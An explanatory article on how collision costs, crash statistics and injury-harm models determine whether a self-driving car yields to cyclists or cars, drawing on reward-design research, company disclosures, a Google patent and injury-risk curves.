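# How crash statistics and collision costs shape whether a self-driving car yields

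## What is a driving cost function, and how does a car learn from one?

A driving cost function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or trajectory of a self-driving car, whose software is designed to keep that number low. A collision adds much more to the number than a delay or a hard stop. Engineers use cost functions in planning software, which compares possible manoeuvres while the car drives, and in training, which adjusts a neural network in simulation until its driving keeps the number low. In both uses, the number assigned to a collision helps determine how much risk the car takes to save a few seconds. If that number is higher for hitting a cyclist than for hitting another car, the vehicle may wait for a cyclist but pull out in front of a car, even when the chance of a collision is equally small.

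Much of the research literature uses the term "reward function" instead, which is a cost function with the sign reversed. According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), reinforcement learning uses rewards, while motion planning and control theory use costs.

### A left turn

In a country that drives on the right, a self-driving car is waiting at a junction to turn left across the oncoming lane. It has a green light but no arrow, so oncoming traffic goes first. The turn takes about four seconds. An oncoming car 75 metres away, travelling at 50 km/h, will reach the crossing point in 5.4 seconds. A cyclist 30 metres away, travelling at 20 km/h, would take the same time. The two situations are the same in timing, even though the cyclist is a vulnerable road user, meaning a person in traffic without a vehicle body around them.

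The software first has to identify what is around the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a blog post by the American robotaxi company, describes one system in which an encoder network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging). The network produces a set of objects with their attributes, along with a more abstract numerical summary of the scene. For the left turn, the useful attributes are the approaching road user's position, speed, size and kind. If the software cannot tell a cyclist from a car, it has no direct way to assign a higher penalty to hitting the cyclist.

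In Waymo's system, a decoder network then predicts what other road users will do and generates possible trajectories for the car itself. A trajectory is a path with a timetable. The cyclist may hold her speed, brake, or pedal harder to get through first. The collision probability is the chance of a collision in this encounter if the car takes a given action. If the car turns now, that is the combined probability of all the futures in which it and the cyclist collide. If the car waits, the probability drops to nearly zero.

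The choice between yielding and proceeding belongs to the driving policy, the rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. Knox and colleagues define it a little more generally, as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions. A policy that minimises expected cost multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the smaller total:

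expected cost of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (cost of the outcome)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose waiting costs 2 units. Turning now carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, which costs 1,000, and a 1-in-10 chance that the other road user has to brake, which costs 5. The expected cost of turning is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the car goes. If a collision instead costs 5,000, the expected cost of turning rises to 5.5 and the car waits, even though a collision is no more likely. The yield threshold is the collision probability above which waiting has the lower expected cost, and it falls as the collision cost rises.

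### Delay, discomfort and injury on one scale

Collisions are only one term in a driving cost function. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Safety terms penalise collisions and sometimes near misses or a short time to collision. Progress terms reward distance covered, speed or arrival, or penalise elapsed time. Comfort terms penalise strong acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and sharp steering. Traffic-rule terms mostly cover lane keeping and speed limits, and occasionally right of way. Knox and colleagues would add fuel, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it.

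These quantities come in different units, and the left turn sets them against each other. Turning now is better for progress and worse for safety. To choose, the software needs to know how much delay is worth how much risk, which is why Knox and colleagues say the attributes have to end up in a single real number. The usual method is a weighted sum:

total cost = w₁ × delay + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × rule violations + w₄ × collisions

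Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the reward functions they reviewed add the terms without weighting them. The problem remains, because the size of each term then determines how much it counts.

An NVIDIA tutorial for Alpamayo, the company's family of open driving models, gives a small example with weights of 1 for progress, −10 for any collision, −5 for leaving the road, and −0.01 for distance from a reference path. The collision weight is the same whatever the car hits.

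In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia trained driving policies on a detailed map of their own city. A simulated vehicle earns 0.25 for each waypoint on its route, and waypoints lie about five seconds apart at the speed limit. A collision subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the vehicle's speed in metres per second and C is a coefficient between 0 and 1. With C at its maximum and a speed of 10 m/s, the penalty is 2, which equals the reward for eight waypoints, or about forty seconds of clear road. The total loss is larger because at these settings a collision also ends the run, so the vehicle can earn no further reward.

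If the penalties in a cost function are badly proportioned, the action with the lowest total can be absurd. Abouelazm and colleagues repeat an example from Knox's work in which an obstacle blocks the road and the car is penalized for every second it waits. If the wait is long enough, driving into the obstacle incurs a smaller penalty than waiting.

### Scoring trajectories while driving

The most direct use of a cost function is in a planner that runs in the car. The planner generates a set of candidate trajectories, scores each one, follows the one with the lowest cost, and repeats the process as the scene changes. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) describes the Predictive Driver Model, a well-known rule-based planner, this way. At the junction, the candidates might include staying put, creeping forward, and turning at once at two or three different speeds. If the car pulls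 out in front of the cyclist, an engineer can look up the scores and see which term determined the choice. A change to the collision weight takes effect the next time the planner runs.

*RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that many leading learned planners have struggled to match the reliability of older, rule-based ones in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions alter what happens next.

A scoring planner can also rely heavily on learning. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that proposes trajectories from camera images, predicts separate scores for their safety, comfort and efficiency, and uses those scores to pick one. Users can change the balance between the scores without retraining the network.

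### Building the costs into a policy

Reinforcement learning uses the cost function during training instead of in the car. The policy, usually a neural network, drives in a simulator. At every step the reward function produces a number, and the sum of these numbers over a whole drive is the return. Over an enormous number of drives, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. It tries to maximise the expected return, which is the expected cost with the sign reversed.

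One of the Tartu networks trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. It learned through self-play, in which 32 vehicles start in a square of the map 200 metres across and the same policy drives every vehicle that moves.

Sisask and colleagues also show how yielding can arise as a by-product of collision costs. They set no penalty for running a stop line, because their map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. When they tested a trained policy in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, it often ran stop signs, and they reviewed recordings of 117 violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle that the policy needed to respond to. In another 24%, it stopped for someone, but before or after the line. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policy had mostly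 learned to give way where doing so prevented a crash, but it had not learned to stop at empty junctions, where failing to stop carried no penalty.

Training builds the probability and cost of a collision into the network's weights, so a policy of this kind need not calculate one or look up the other at the junction. The probabilities come from the simulator. If simulated cyclists brake more readily than real ones, the policy will learn to treat turning in front of them as safer than it is. Changing the cost of a collision normally means training again. The Tartu group avoided this by varying the reward coefficients at random during training and giving them to the network as inputs, so that one policy can drive cautiously or recklessly depending on the settings. But their policies can only infer from size and speed whether an object is a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian, because the perception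 software on their real vehicle does not distinguish them.

### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning needs no cost function at all. Engineers collect recordings of human driving and train the network to make the human's action as probable as possible in each recorded situation. Whatever the drivers cared about enters the policy indirectly. If they left bigger gaps for cyclists than for cars, the policy will tend to do the same, and no one will have written down by how much. (Researchers can also work backwards from such recordings to the costs that would explain them.)

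Imitation is weak in rare events because good drivers seldom come close to a crash, so the recordings contain few examples of how to avoid one. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows an imitation-trained policy driving straight into a car that slows to a halt ahead of it. After self-play training, the same network slows down, waits for the car to stop and steers round it.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The team, mostly from Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco to train a policy that maximised the sum of the expected return and the likelihood of the human drivers' actions. The collision part of the reward stays at zero until another vehicle comes within a metre, then falls as the gap shrinks. The other part works similarly for the edge of the road. On the hardest test scenarios,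 the combined policy had over 38% fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than imitation alone. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the combination, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly. Such a simple reward was enough because the human recordings supplied everything else, so the reward only partly explains why such a policy yields.

### What companies use and what they disclose

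Commercial systems mix these methods, in proportions only partly known to outsiders. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving. In 2025 it said that it now trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties, and that a separate layer of software in the car verifies the trajectories the network produces. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Unlike a cost, a limit cannot be outweighed by time saved. Another model, the Critic, detects driving that falls short on safety, legality, smoothness or comfort, and helps produce training material.

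Tesla has gone further towards a single network. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI team, described a system that takes in raw video and puts out the next steering and acceleration command. He gave the difficulty of writing costs by hand as a reason for the change. If a large puddle lies on a two-way road with nothing coming, a person sees at once that the car should go round it through the oncoming lane. An engineer would have to weigh driving through the puddle against the risk of using the wrong lane, and do the same for countless other small dilemmas. Elluswamy made the same case in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). Tesla still uses explicit rewards in training, though. The release notes in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions* mention an upgraded reinforcement learning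 stage and, for small animals, "adding rewards for better proactive safety".

Imitation is still the common starting point in the field. Wang writes in *DriveZero* (2026) that most end-to-end systems, which are trained as a whole to turn sensor data into driving, learn from human driving logs. Urtasun, who founded the self-driving truck company Waabi, said in Observer's *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026) that such black-box networks have become mainstream in driver assistance, where a human is still on board. Reinforcement learning is catching up quickly in research. Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that policies trained purely by self-play come close to the best results on planning benchmarks.

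None of this shows how large the penalty for hitting a cyclist is. Waymo's 2025 post mentions rewards and penalties but doesn't give the size of any, and Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, summed up the post as "a little more of its secret sauce". Tesla's release notes give no values either. Even an open release can leave out training details. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA published the trained weights of Alpamayo 1 but neither its 80,000 hours of driving data nor its training recipe. The collision costs that the public can inspect therefore come mostly from academic papers and tutorials, and they may be nothing like those used in robotaxis.

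### Frequency, probability and harm

People discussing cyclists and self-driving cars often fail to distinguish between how common a type of crash is, how likely a crash is at a given moment, and how bad it would be.

Suppose a city records 500 left-turn crashes in a year, 450 with oncoming cars and 50 with oncoming cyclists. If turning drivers met 9 million oncoming cars and 200,000 oncoming cyclists that year, there was one crash per 20,000 encounters with a car and one per 4,000 with a cyclist, so the crash rate was five times as high for cyclists. The number of encounters is called the exposure, and a crash count is a poor measure of risk without it.

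Even the corrected rate is an average over conditions that include darkness, rain, parked vans and inattentive drivers. The car at the junction is turning with a cyclist 30 metres away in plain view, and the collision probability for this turn may be far below or far above the city's average. The crash record can serve as a starting estimate, or as a check on the prediction software over many encounters, but it cannot replace a prediction for the specific turn.

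Harm is the estimated severity of injury to a person if the collision happens. It depends on speed and on what surrounds the person. It belongs in the cost of the outcome, which the expected-cost formula multiplies by the probability of the collision. If the prediction software already accounts for how often cyclists are hit, raising the cost of hitting them for the same reason counts that frequency twice. A flat collision penalty leaves out harm. As Abouelazm and colleagues observe, the penalty is the same for a minor low-speed bump as for striking a pedestrian at high speed.

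## How do collision costs decide whether the car yields or proceeds?

An engineer who assigns a cost to waiting and to each kind of collision can calculate separate yield thresholds for cyclists and cars.

### The yield threshold

In the simplest version of the left turn, the car has two options. If it waits, it loses some time, which costs w, and runs no risk of a crash. If it turns now, it loses no time, but there is a probability p of a collision that costs C. The expected costs are:

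waiting: w

turning now: p × C

The car yields when p × C is greater than w. Dividing both sides by C gives the yield threshold:

yield threshold = w / C

Doubling the collision cost, C, halves the probability of a crash at which the car starts to yield. Doubling both C and the cost of waiting, w, leaves that threshold unchanged, so engineers can measure the two costs in dollars, seconds or arbitrary points as long as both use the same unit.

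The same rule appears in weather forecasting. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss from bad weather, which is worth taking once the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. A similar test in American negligence law compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss.

Any other cost of turning lowers the threshold. In the earlier example, waiting cost 2 and the chance of making the other road user brake cost 0.5, so the car turns only if the expected collision cost is below 1.5. The threshold is therefore 0.15% when C is 1,000 and 0.03% when C is 5,000. The collision probability was 0.1%, so the car turns in the first case and waits in the second.

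The cost of waiting covers only the delay that the car can still avoid. Time already spent at the junction is the same whichever action the car takes, so it doesn't affect the decision. If a stream of traffic follows the cyclist, the expected wait might be a minute instead of ten seconds. With a fixed cost per second, w is then six times as high, and the car accepts six times the collision probability.

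Some planners have no explicit collision cost. According to *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025), planners commonly either minimise the collision probability or keep it within a limit. A fixed limit still implies a cost. If waiting costs 1 and the planner rejects any turn with a collision probability above 0.01%, it behaves as if a collision cost 10,000. But the limit doesn't change as the wait gets longer, whereas a planner with a fixed collision cost would accept a higher probability.

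### The same gap in front of a car and a cyclist

In this example with invented numbers, waiting costs 1, hitting a car costs 2,000 and hitting a cyclist costs 20,000. The cost ratio, which is the cost of hitting a cyclist divided by the cost of hitting a car, is 10. The yield threshold is 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) for the car and 1 in 20,000 (0.005%) for the cyclist.

| Approaching road user | Collision probability | Expected collision cost | Cost of waiting | What the self-driving car does |
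|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.02% | 0.4 | 1 | Proceeds |
| Cyclist | 0.02% | 4 | 1 | Yields |
| Car | 0.1% | 2 | 1 | Yields |
| Cyclist | 0.004% | 0.8 | 1 | Proceeds |

In the first two rows a collision is equally likely, but the car yields only to the cyclist. The kind of road user changes the decision only when the probability of a collision is between the two thresholds, 0.005% and 0.05%. Below that range the car turns in front of either road user, and above it the car waits for both. A higher cost ratio widens the range, but most encounters may still fall outside it.

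The last two rows reverse the result, and the self-driving car yields only to the oncoming car. This could happen if the oncoming car is speeding and the cyclist is still far away. Hitting the cyclist would have ten times the collision cost, but it is 25 times less likely. A city's crash counts cannot supply these probabilities because they apply to a single encounter.

The cyclist in the last row is close to the threshold. If the true probability is 0.006% instead of 0.004%, the expected cost of turning is 1.2 and the car should have waited. Engineers would struggle to measure such a difference because crashes are rare. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, writes that a typical American driver crashes about once every 160,000 miles, or every 12 years. He expected that even with large amounts of data from automated cars, plausible crash probabilities for each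 of the many possible situations would take some time to establish.

Changing how the costs are weighted can also drastically change how the car drives. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a merging car yielded and kept a safe distance under one set of weights, but accelerated into a crash under another set that gave little priority to collision risk.

Official values for time and life imply a much lower threshold than the invented costs do. Caltrans, California's transportation department, lists a federal value of $21.80 per person-hour for local personal travel in 2024 dollars. At that rate, ten seconds of one passenger's time is worth about 6 cents. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values a statistical life at $13.7 million for the same base year. A statistical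 life is one expected death prevented, for example by reducing the risk of death by one percentage point for each of 100 people.

Suppose that one in a hundred collisions with cyclists at this junction is fatal and the rest do no harm. The average collision then costs $137,000, and the yield threshold for a ten-second wait is about 1 in 2.3 million. That is more than a hundred times lower than the 0.005% in the example, and counting injuries would lower the threshold further. A threshold that low is useful only if the prediction software can distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-100,000 risk.

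### Crashes caused by waiting

Waiting can also cause a crash, if the driver behind expects the car to go and runs into it. Call the probability of a rear-end crash q and its cost R. The car now yields when p × C is greater than w + q × R, so:

yield threshold = (w + q × R) / C

With the invented costs and a 0.02% chance of hitting the cyclist, turning has an expected cost of 4. Waiting costs 1 in lost time, so the car yields as long as the expected cost of a rear-end crash is below 3. If the vehicle behind is a car and R is 2,000, the probability of a rear-end crash must be below 0.15%. If it is a motorcycle and R is 20,000, the limit is 0.015%, or about 1 in 6,700. The high cost of a crash with a vulnerable road user can therefore make the car avoid braking suddenly when one is behind it, just as it can make the car yield to one in front.

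The risk also depends on how the car yields. A car already stopped in a turning lane adds little risk by staying there, while one that rolls up to a green light and then brakes hard adds much more. A planner that scores many trajectories can reduce q and still yield by choosing one that slows down earlier and more gently.

A crash of this kind happened in Las Vegas on 24 April 2024. According to the robotaxi company Zoox, one of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit it from behind. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated and found in its closing report, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries.

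In March 2025, Zoox filed a recall for software that it had already replaced, although it considered the risk too small to count as a safety defect. The filing described two faults, according to Claims Journal (2025). The software could overreact to a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk just after the light turned green, and it could wrongly anticipate a collision with a rider approaching quickly from behind. The second fault is an error in the collision probability. The first could have come from either the probability or the collision cost, and Zoox published neither.

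### People who learn that the car always yields

The threshold formula treats the collision probability as fixed, but people respond to what the car does. If pedestrians learn that it always stops, they can step out in front of it every time, and on a busy street it may hardly move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Each decision to yield may seem to add little delay, but yielding every time makes later delays more common.

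In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a model in which the vehicle and the pedestrian play a repeated game of chicken, each choosing at every step to go fast or slow. They count every cost in seconds and set the vehicle's crash penalty at 100. Under the simple threshold, a vehicle that loses one second by slowing down would slow down whenever the collision probability exceeded 1%. In the game, the best strategy is partly random. Each player becomes more likely to slow down as the two get closer, but neither is ever certain to, so the pedestrian always has some reason to give way.

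In a trial of this approach with a real vehicle, 27 volunteers each made 20 crossings. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to take small steps, and an operator on board could cut the power at any moment. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts. Nobody was hurt, but the operator made three emergency stops for volunteers who later said they had been testing the operator on purpose.

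The volunteers' behaviour best fitted a crash penalty of just 3 seconds. Soni and Fox do not take this as the value people place on avoiding a real crash, because the vehicle was too slow to do much harm, the volunteers knew that someone could stop it, and the model counts an uncomfortably close pass as a crash. The last point may be useful for design, because a vehicle might be able to discourage people from stepping out by passing uncomfortably close, without any real threat of hitting them.

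### Uncertainty about the type of road user

So far the car has known whether it faces a car or a cyclist. Now imagine a single light approaching at dusk. The software estimates an 80% chance that it is a car with a broken headlight and a 20% chance that it is a cyclist. With the same invented costs, and assuming that a collision is equally likely in either case, the expected cost of a collision is:

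0.8 × 2,000 + 0.2 × 20,000 = 5,600

At a collision probability of 0.02%, turning has an expected cost of 1.12, which is more than the cost of waiting, so the car yields. If the perception software passes on only the more likely label, "car", the planner uses a collision cost of 2,000, so the expected cost of turning falls to 0.4 and the car proceeds. Turning and waiting have equal expected costs when there is a one-in-six chance that the light belongs to a cyclist.

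Machine learning researchers call such decisions cost-sensitive classification, where some mistakes are worse than others. The general rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is to estimate the probability of each class and then choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Under this rule, it can be right to act as if the less likely class were true. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

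Many engineers had tried to account for unequal costs by changing the proportion of each class in a classifier's training data. Elkan argues that this has little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision tree methods of the time. He recommends training on the unaltered data and applying the costs when making the decision. In a self-driving car, the perception software would output probabilities, such as "80% car, 20% cyclist", and the planner would apply the costs. Modern neural networks may respond differently to changes in the training data, but the planner would still need the probabilities.

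Those probabilities have to be accurate. If the software estimates a 5% chance of a cyclist when the evidence supports 20%, the expected collision cost falls to 2,900 and the car proceeds. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, tends to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

Even a well-calibrated classifier can be wrong in a new place. Elkan derives a formula for correcting its output when the classes become more or less common. Suppose cyclists made up 2% of approaching road users in the training data but make up 10% in the city where the car now drives. If cyclists and cars look the same as before, an output of 5% should become about 22%, which is enough to make the car in the example yield. The correction uses cyclists' share of road users, not how many crashes they have.

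Besides a planner's uncertainty about an object's type, *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) lists uncertainty about what a road user will do and whether the detected object exists at all. At a collision probability of 0.02%, the car should yield to a possible cyclist if there is more than a 25% chance that the cyclist is real. Unstable labels contributed to the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a test car's software kept reclassifying a woman pushing a bicycle.

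Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known German credit dataset sets the cost of refusing a loan at 1 if the customer would have repaid it and 0 if not, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The equivalent mistake in driving would be to count the time lost by waiting only when the wait turned out to be unnecessary, since the car loses that time either way. This mistake hardly changes the yield threshold when collision costs are in the thousands, but other baseline errors can reverse a decision.

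### Google's lane-change example

*Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), a patent granted to Google, applies expected costs to a lane change. It describes a car that has stopped behind a large truck and cannot see the traffic light properly. The car could move into the left lane for a better view. The patent calls this "active sensing", which means acting to get better information.

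The car has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly from where it is and a 90% chance from the left lane. Full knowledge of the light is worth 100 points, so moving there has an expected gain of 30 points. The car compares this gain with the penalties for a list of bad events. Each penalty is the event's magnitude, which expresses its severity, multiplied by its probability.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
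|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses other useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 0% (no turn planned) | 0 |

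The penalties add up to a risk cost of 8. Subtracting that from the gain of 30 leaves a score of 22. The car acts if the score is above 10, so it changes lanes.

Hitting a pedestrian has the largest magnitude, 5 to 20 times that of the vehicle crashes, but contributes only 1 point of the total penalty of 8. The crash from behind contributes 3 because it is 30 times as likely as hitting a pedestrian. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian rises from 0.001% to 0.02%, the pedestrian penalty rises from 1 to 20, the score falls to 3 and the car stays in its lane. If the pedestrian magnitude were 10,000, the same as for the crash from behind, the penalty would be only 2, the score would be 21 and the car would still change lanes. The car stops changing lanes when the chance of hitting a pedestrian reaches 0.013% with the patent's magnitude, or 0.13% with the lower one.

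The table also implies some odd trade-offs. If the car does plan to turn right, the last row adds 50 points, which raises the risk cost to 58 and keeps the car in its lane. Those 50 points far exceed the 6.5 points for all the possible collisions combined. They also equal the penalty for a 1-in-2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian, so having to find another route counts as equally bad. Someone who set the penalties one at a time could easily miss this.

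The choice of baseline matters here too. Teller and Lombrozo allow the car to count either all the risk in the new lane or only the difference from its current lane. In another passage they mention a 0.1% chance of hitting a pedestrian in the lane by the kerb and a 0.07% chance in the lane nearer the middle. At a magnitude of 100,000, those are penalties of 100 and 70. A car that counts only the new lane's risk would add 70 points against moving and stay by the kerb, where it is more likely to hit someone. A car that compares the lanes would count 30 points in favour of moving. (One passage in the patent subtracts the two risks in the wrong order, which would make a more dangerous lane score better.)

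The table has no row for cyclists. Elsewhere, Teller and Lombrozo suggest a higher magnitude for hitting a police car or ambulance than other vehicles, and they count annoyed passengers as a bad event. They describe the example's details as illustrative, and there is no evidence that Google used these values in a car. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, later received a patent on the same idea, Teller and Lombrozo's *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (2022), but a patent does not require its owner to use the invention.

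## How is the harm of hitting a cyclist or a car estimated?

Crash records offer a firmer basis for estimating harm than the points in Google's patent, which gives no reason for counting a collision with a pedestrian as 100,000 points instead of 10,000. Investigators and hospitals record how badly people were hurt in collisions, and researchers fit curves that relate those injuries to the speed and type of crash. A planner can then use the curves to estimate the harm of a possible collision.

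Most of these curves use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). A person's maximum score, or MAIS, is the grade of their worst injury. The usual threshold is MAIS3+, at least one injury graded 3 (serious) or higher. This threshold misses some injuries with lasting effects. *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, points out that some leg injuries with lifelong effects are only MAIS 2, and that even a MAIS 1 neck injury can cause long-term problems.

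### A harm model from American crash records

A planner has to estimate harm for a very large number of possible collisions each time it plans, so the calculation must be quick. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) built a simple model from the Crash Report Sampling System, NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. They fitted one logistic regression for protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and another for unprotected ones, such as cyclists and pedestrians. Each regression fits an S-shaped curve to a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether the person had a MAIS3+ injury. The model uses the probability of that injury as its measure of harm.

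The main input is delta-v, the change in speed that a road user undergoes in the collision. For road user A, hit by road user B, the formula is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

The masses are m_A and m_B, the speeds just before impact are v_A and v_B, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives their relative speed. The fraction in front divides that speed between them, so the lighter road user has the larger change in speed. The formula assumes that the two move together after the impact. If they bounce apart, both changes in speed are larger.

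The second formula turns delta-v into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

The three coefficients come from the regressions. c₁ determines how steeply harm rises with delta-v, c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit, and c₀ shifts the whole curve. Neither the paper nor the dissertation that followed, Geisslinger's *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives their values, but the dissertation plots the resulting curves. They show that an unprotected person is more likely to be seriously injured than someone in a vehicle at the same delta-v. The planner's code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, is open, and its credits include Tobias Geissenberger's bachelor's thesis on harm prediction.

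Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a reinforcement learning agent with a cost of this kind, which combines collision probability and the severity of harm.

### How a collision divides the change in speed

Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 30 km/h:

cyclist: 1,500 / 1,590 × 30 ≈ 28 km/h

car: 90 / 1,590 × 30 ≈ 2 km/h

If the car hits another 1,500 kg car at the same relative speed, each car undergoes 15 km/h.

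The people inside a self-driving car would barely feel a collision with a cyclist. A cost function that counts only harm to them therefore assigns a lower cost to hitting a cyclist than to hitting another car, and the self-driving car would accept a higher collision probability in front of a cyclist than in front of a car. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that manufacturers have a commercial reason to build something like this, because passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them regardless of the harm to others.

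Counting the harm on both sides avoids that result, but there is more than one way to combine it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the probability that someone in at least one of the two vehicles is injured:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

Suppose two vehicles each carry one person, and each person has a 40% probability of injury. If the injuries are independent, the probability that at least one person is injured is 64%, while the expected number of injured people is 0.8. A cost function meant to count injured people should add the two probabilities without subtracting the probability that both are injured.

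The harm formula has a weakness at low delta-v. A logistic curve never quite reaches zero, so it assigns some harm even to a collision that changes nobody's speed. Geisslinger acknowledges this but considers it unimportant, because two objects at a standstill don't collide. In the example, though, the car's delta-v is only 2 km/h in a collision that could badly injure the cyclist. The model will tend to overstate the harm to the car's occupants, and so the total cost of the crash. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark that tests driving software around simulated pedestrians, gives an idea of how large the error can be. It uses a published curve for serious pedestrian injury:

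P(MAIS3+) = 1 / (1 + e^(3.164 − 0.288 × v))

where v is the impact speed in metres per second. At a speed of zero, the probability is still 4%.

In a left turn, the delta-v formula can give similar values for a cyclist and an oncoming car. Suppose the self-driving car is turning at 15 km/h and crosses the other road user's path at a right angle. If a cyclist is approaching at 20 km/h, the relative speed is 25 km/h and the cyclist's delta-v is about 24 km/h. If a car is approaching at 50 km/h, the relative speed is 52 km/h and each car's delta-v is about 26 km/h. The oncoming car's higher speed roughly offsets the effect of the cyclist's lower mass. The remaining difference in harm depends on the cyclist's lack of protection and the larger number of people whom a crash between two cars could injure.

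### Injury curves for pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants

In *Safe speeds*, Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022) used a single source, the German In-Depth Accident Study, to estimate how injury risk varies with closing speed for four kinds of road user. Closing speed is the relative speed of the two road users in a collision. The data covered 1,242 pedestrians, 2,477 cyclists, 424 motorcyclists and 7,383 car drivers, all in collisions with the front of a passenger car. The table shows the closing speed at which a person of median age in each group has a 10% risk of a MAIS3+ injury.

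| Road user | Median age | Closing speed at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 46 | 29 km/h |
| Cyclist | 39 | 44 km/h |
| Motorcyclist | 37 | 48 km/h |
| Car driver | 39 | 112 km/h |

The driver's figure of 112 km/h is two and a half times the cyclist's 44 km/h, but a large part of the gap comes from mass. When two cars of equal mass collide at a closing speed of 112 km/h, each undergoes a change in velocity (delta-v) of 56 km/h, while a 90 kg cyclist hit by a car at 44 km/h undergoes about 42 km/h. Measured by delta-v, the driver can withstand about a third more than the cyclist.

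The cyclists also fared better than the pedestrians. According to the Road Safety Foundation's review, Lübbe and colleagues speculated that helmets and fitness might help explain this, and that more of the cyclists' injuries came from falling to the ground than from contact with the car. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), which used the same German database, found that at every speed cyclists were more likely to be severely or fatally injured than people in an opposing car, and that their risk rose more sharply as speed increased.

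Researchers agree less about the absolute level of risk. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (2024), Monfort and Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed 202 American crashes and found that a pedestrian's risk of serious injury reaches 10% at 24 km/h, compared with 29 km/h in Germany. An Australian study by Jurewicz and colleagues, also in the Road Safety Foundation's review, put the speed for a 10% risk at about 20 km/h, and the curve in HABIT implies 12 km/h. At an impact speed of 30 km/h, the HABIT curve gives a 32% risk of serious injury, while Monfort and Mueller's formula gives 16% for an average pedestrian and vehicle. Two planners using different published curves could therefore assign harms that differ by a factor of two to the same collision.

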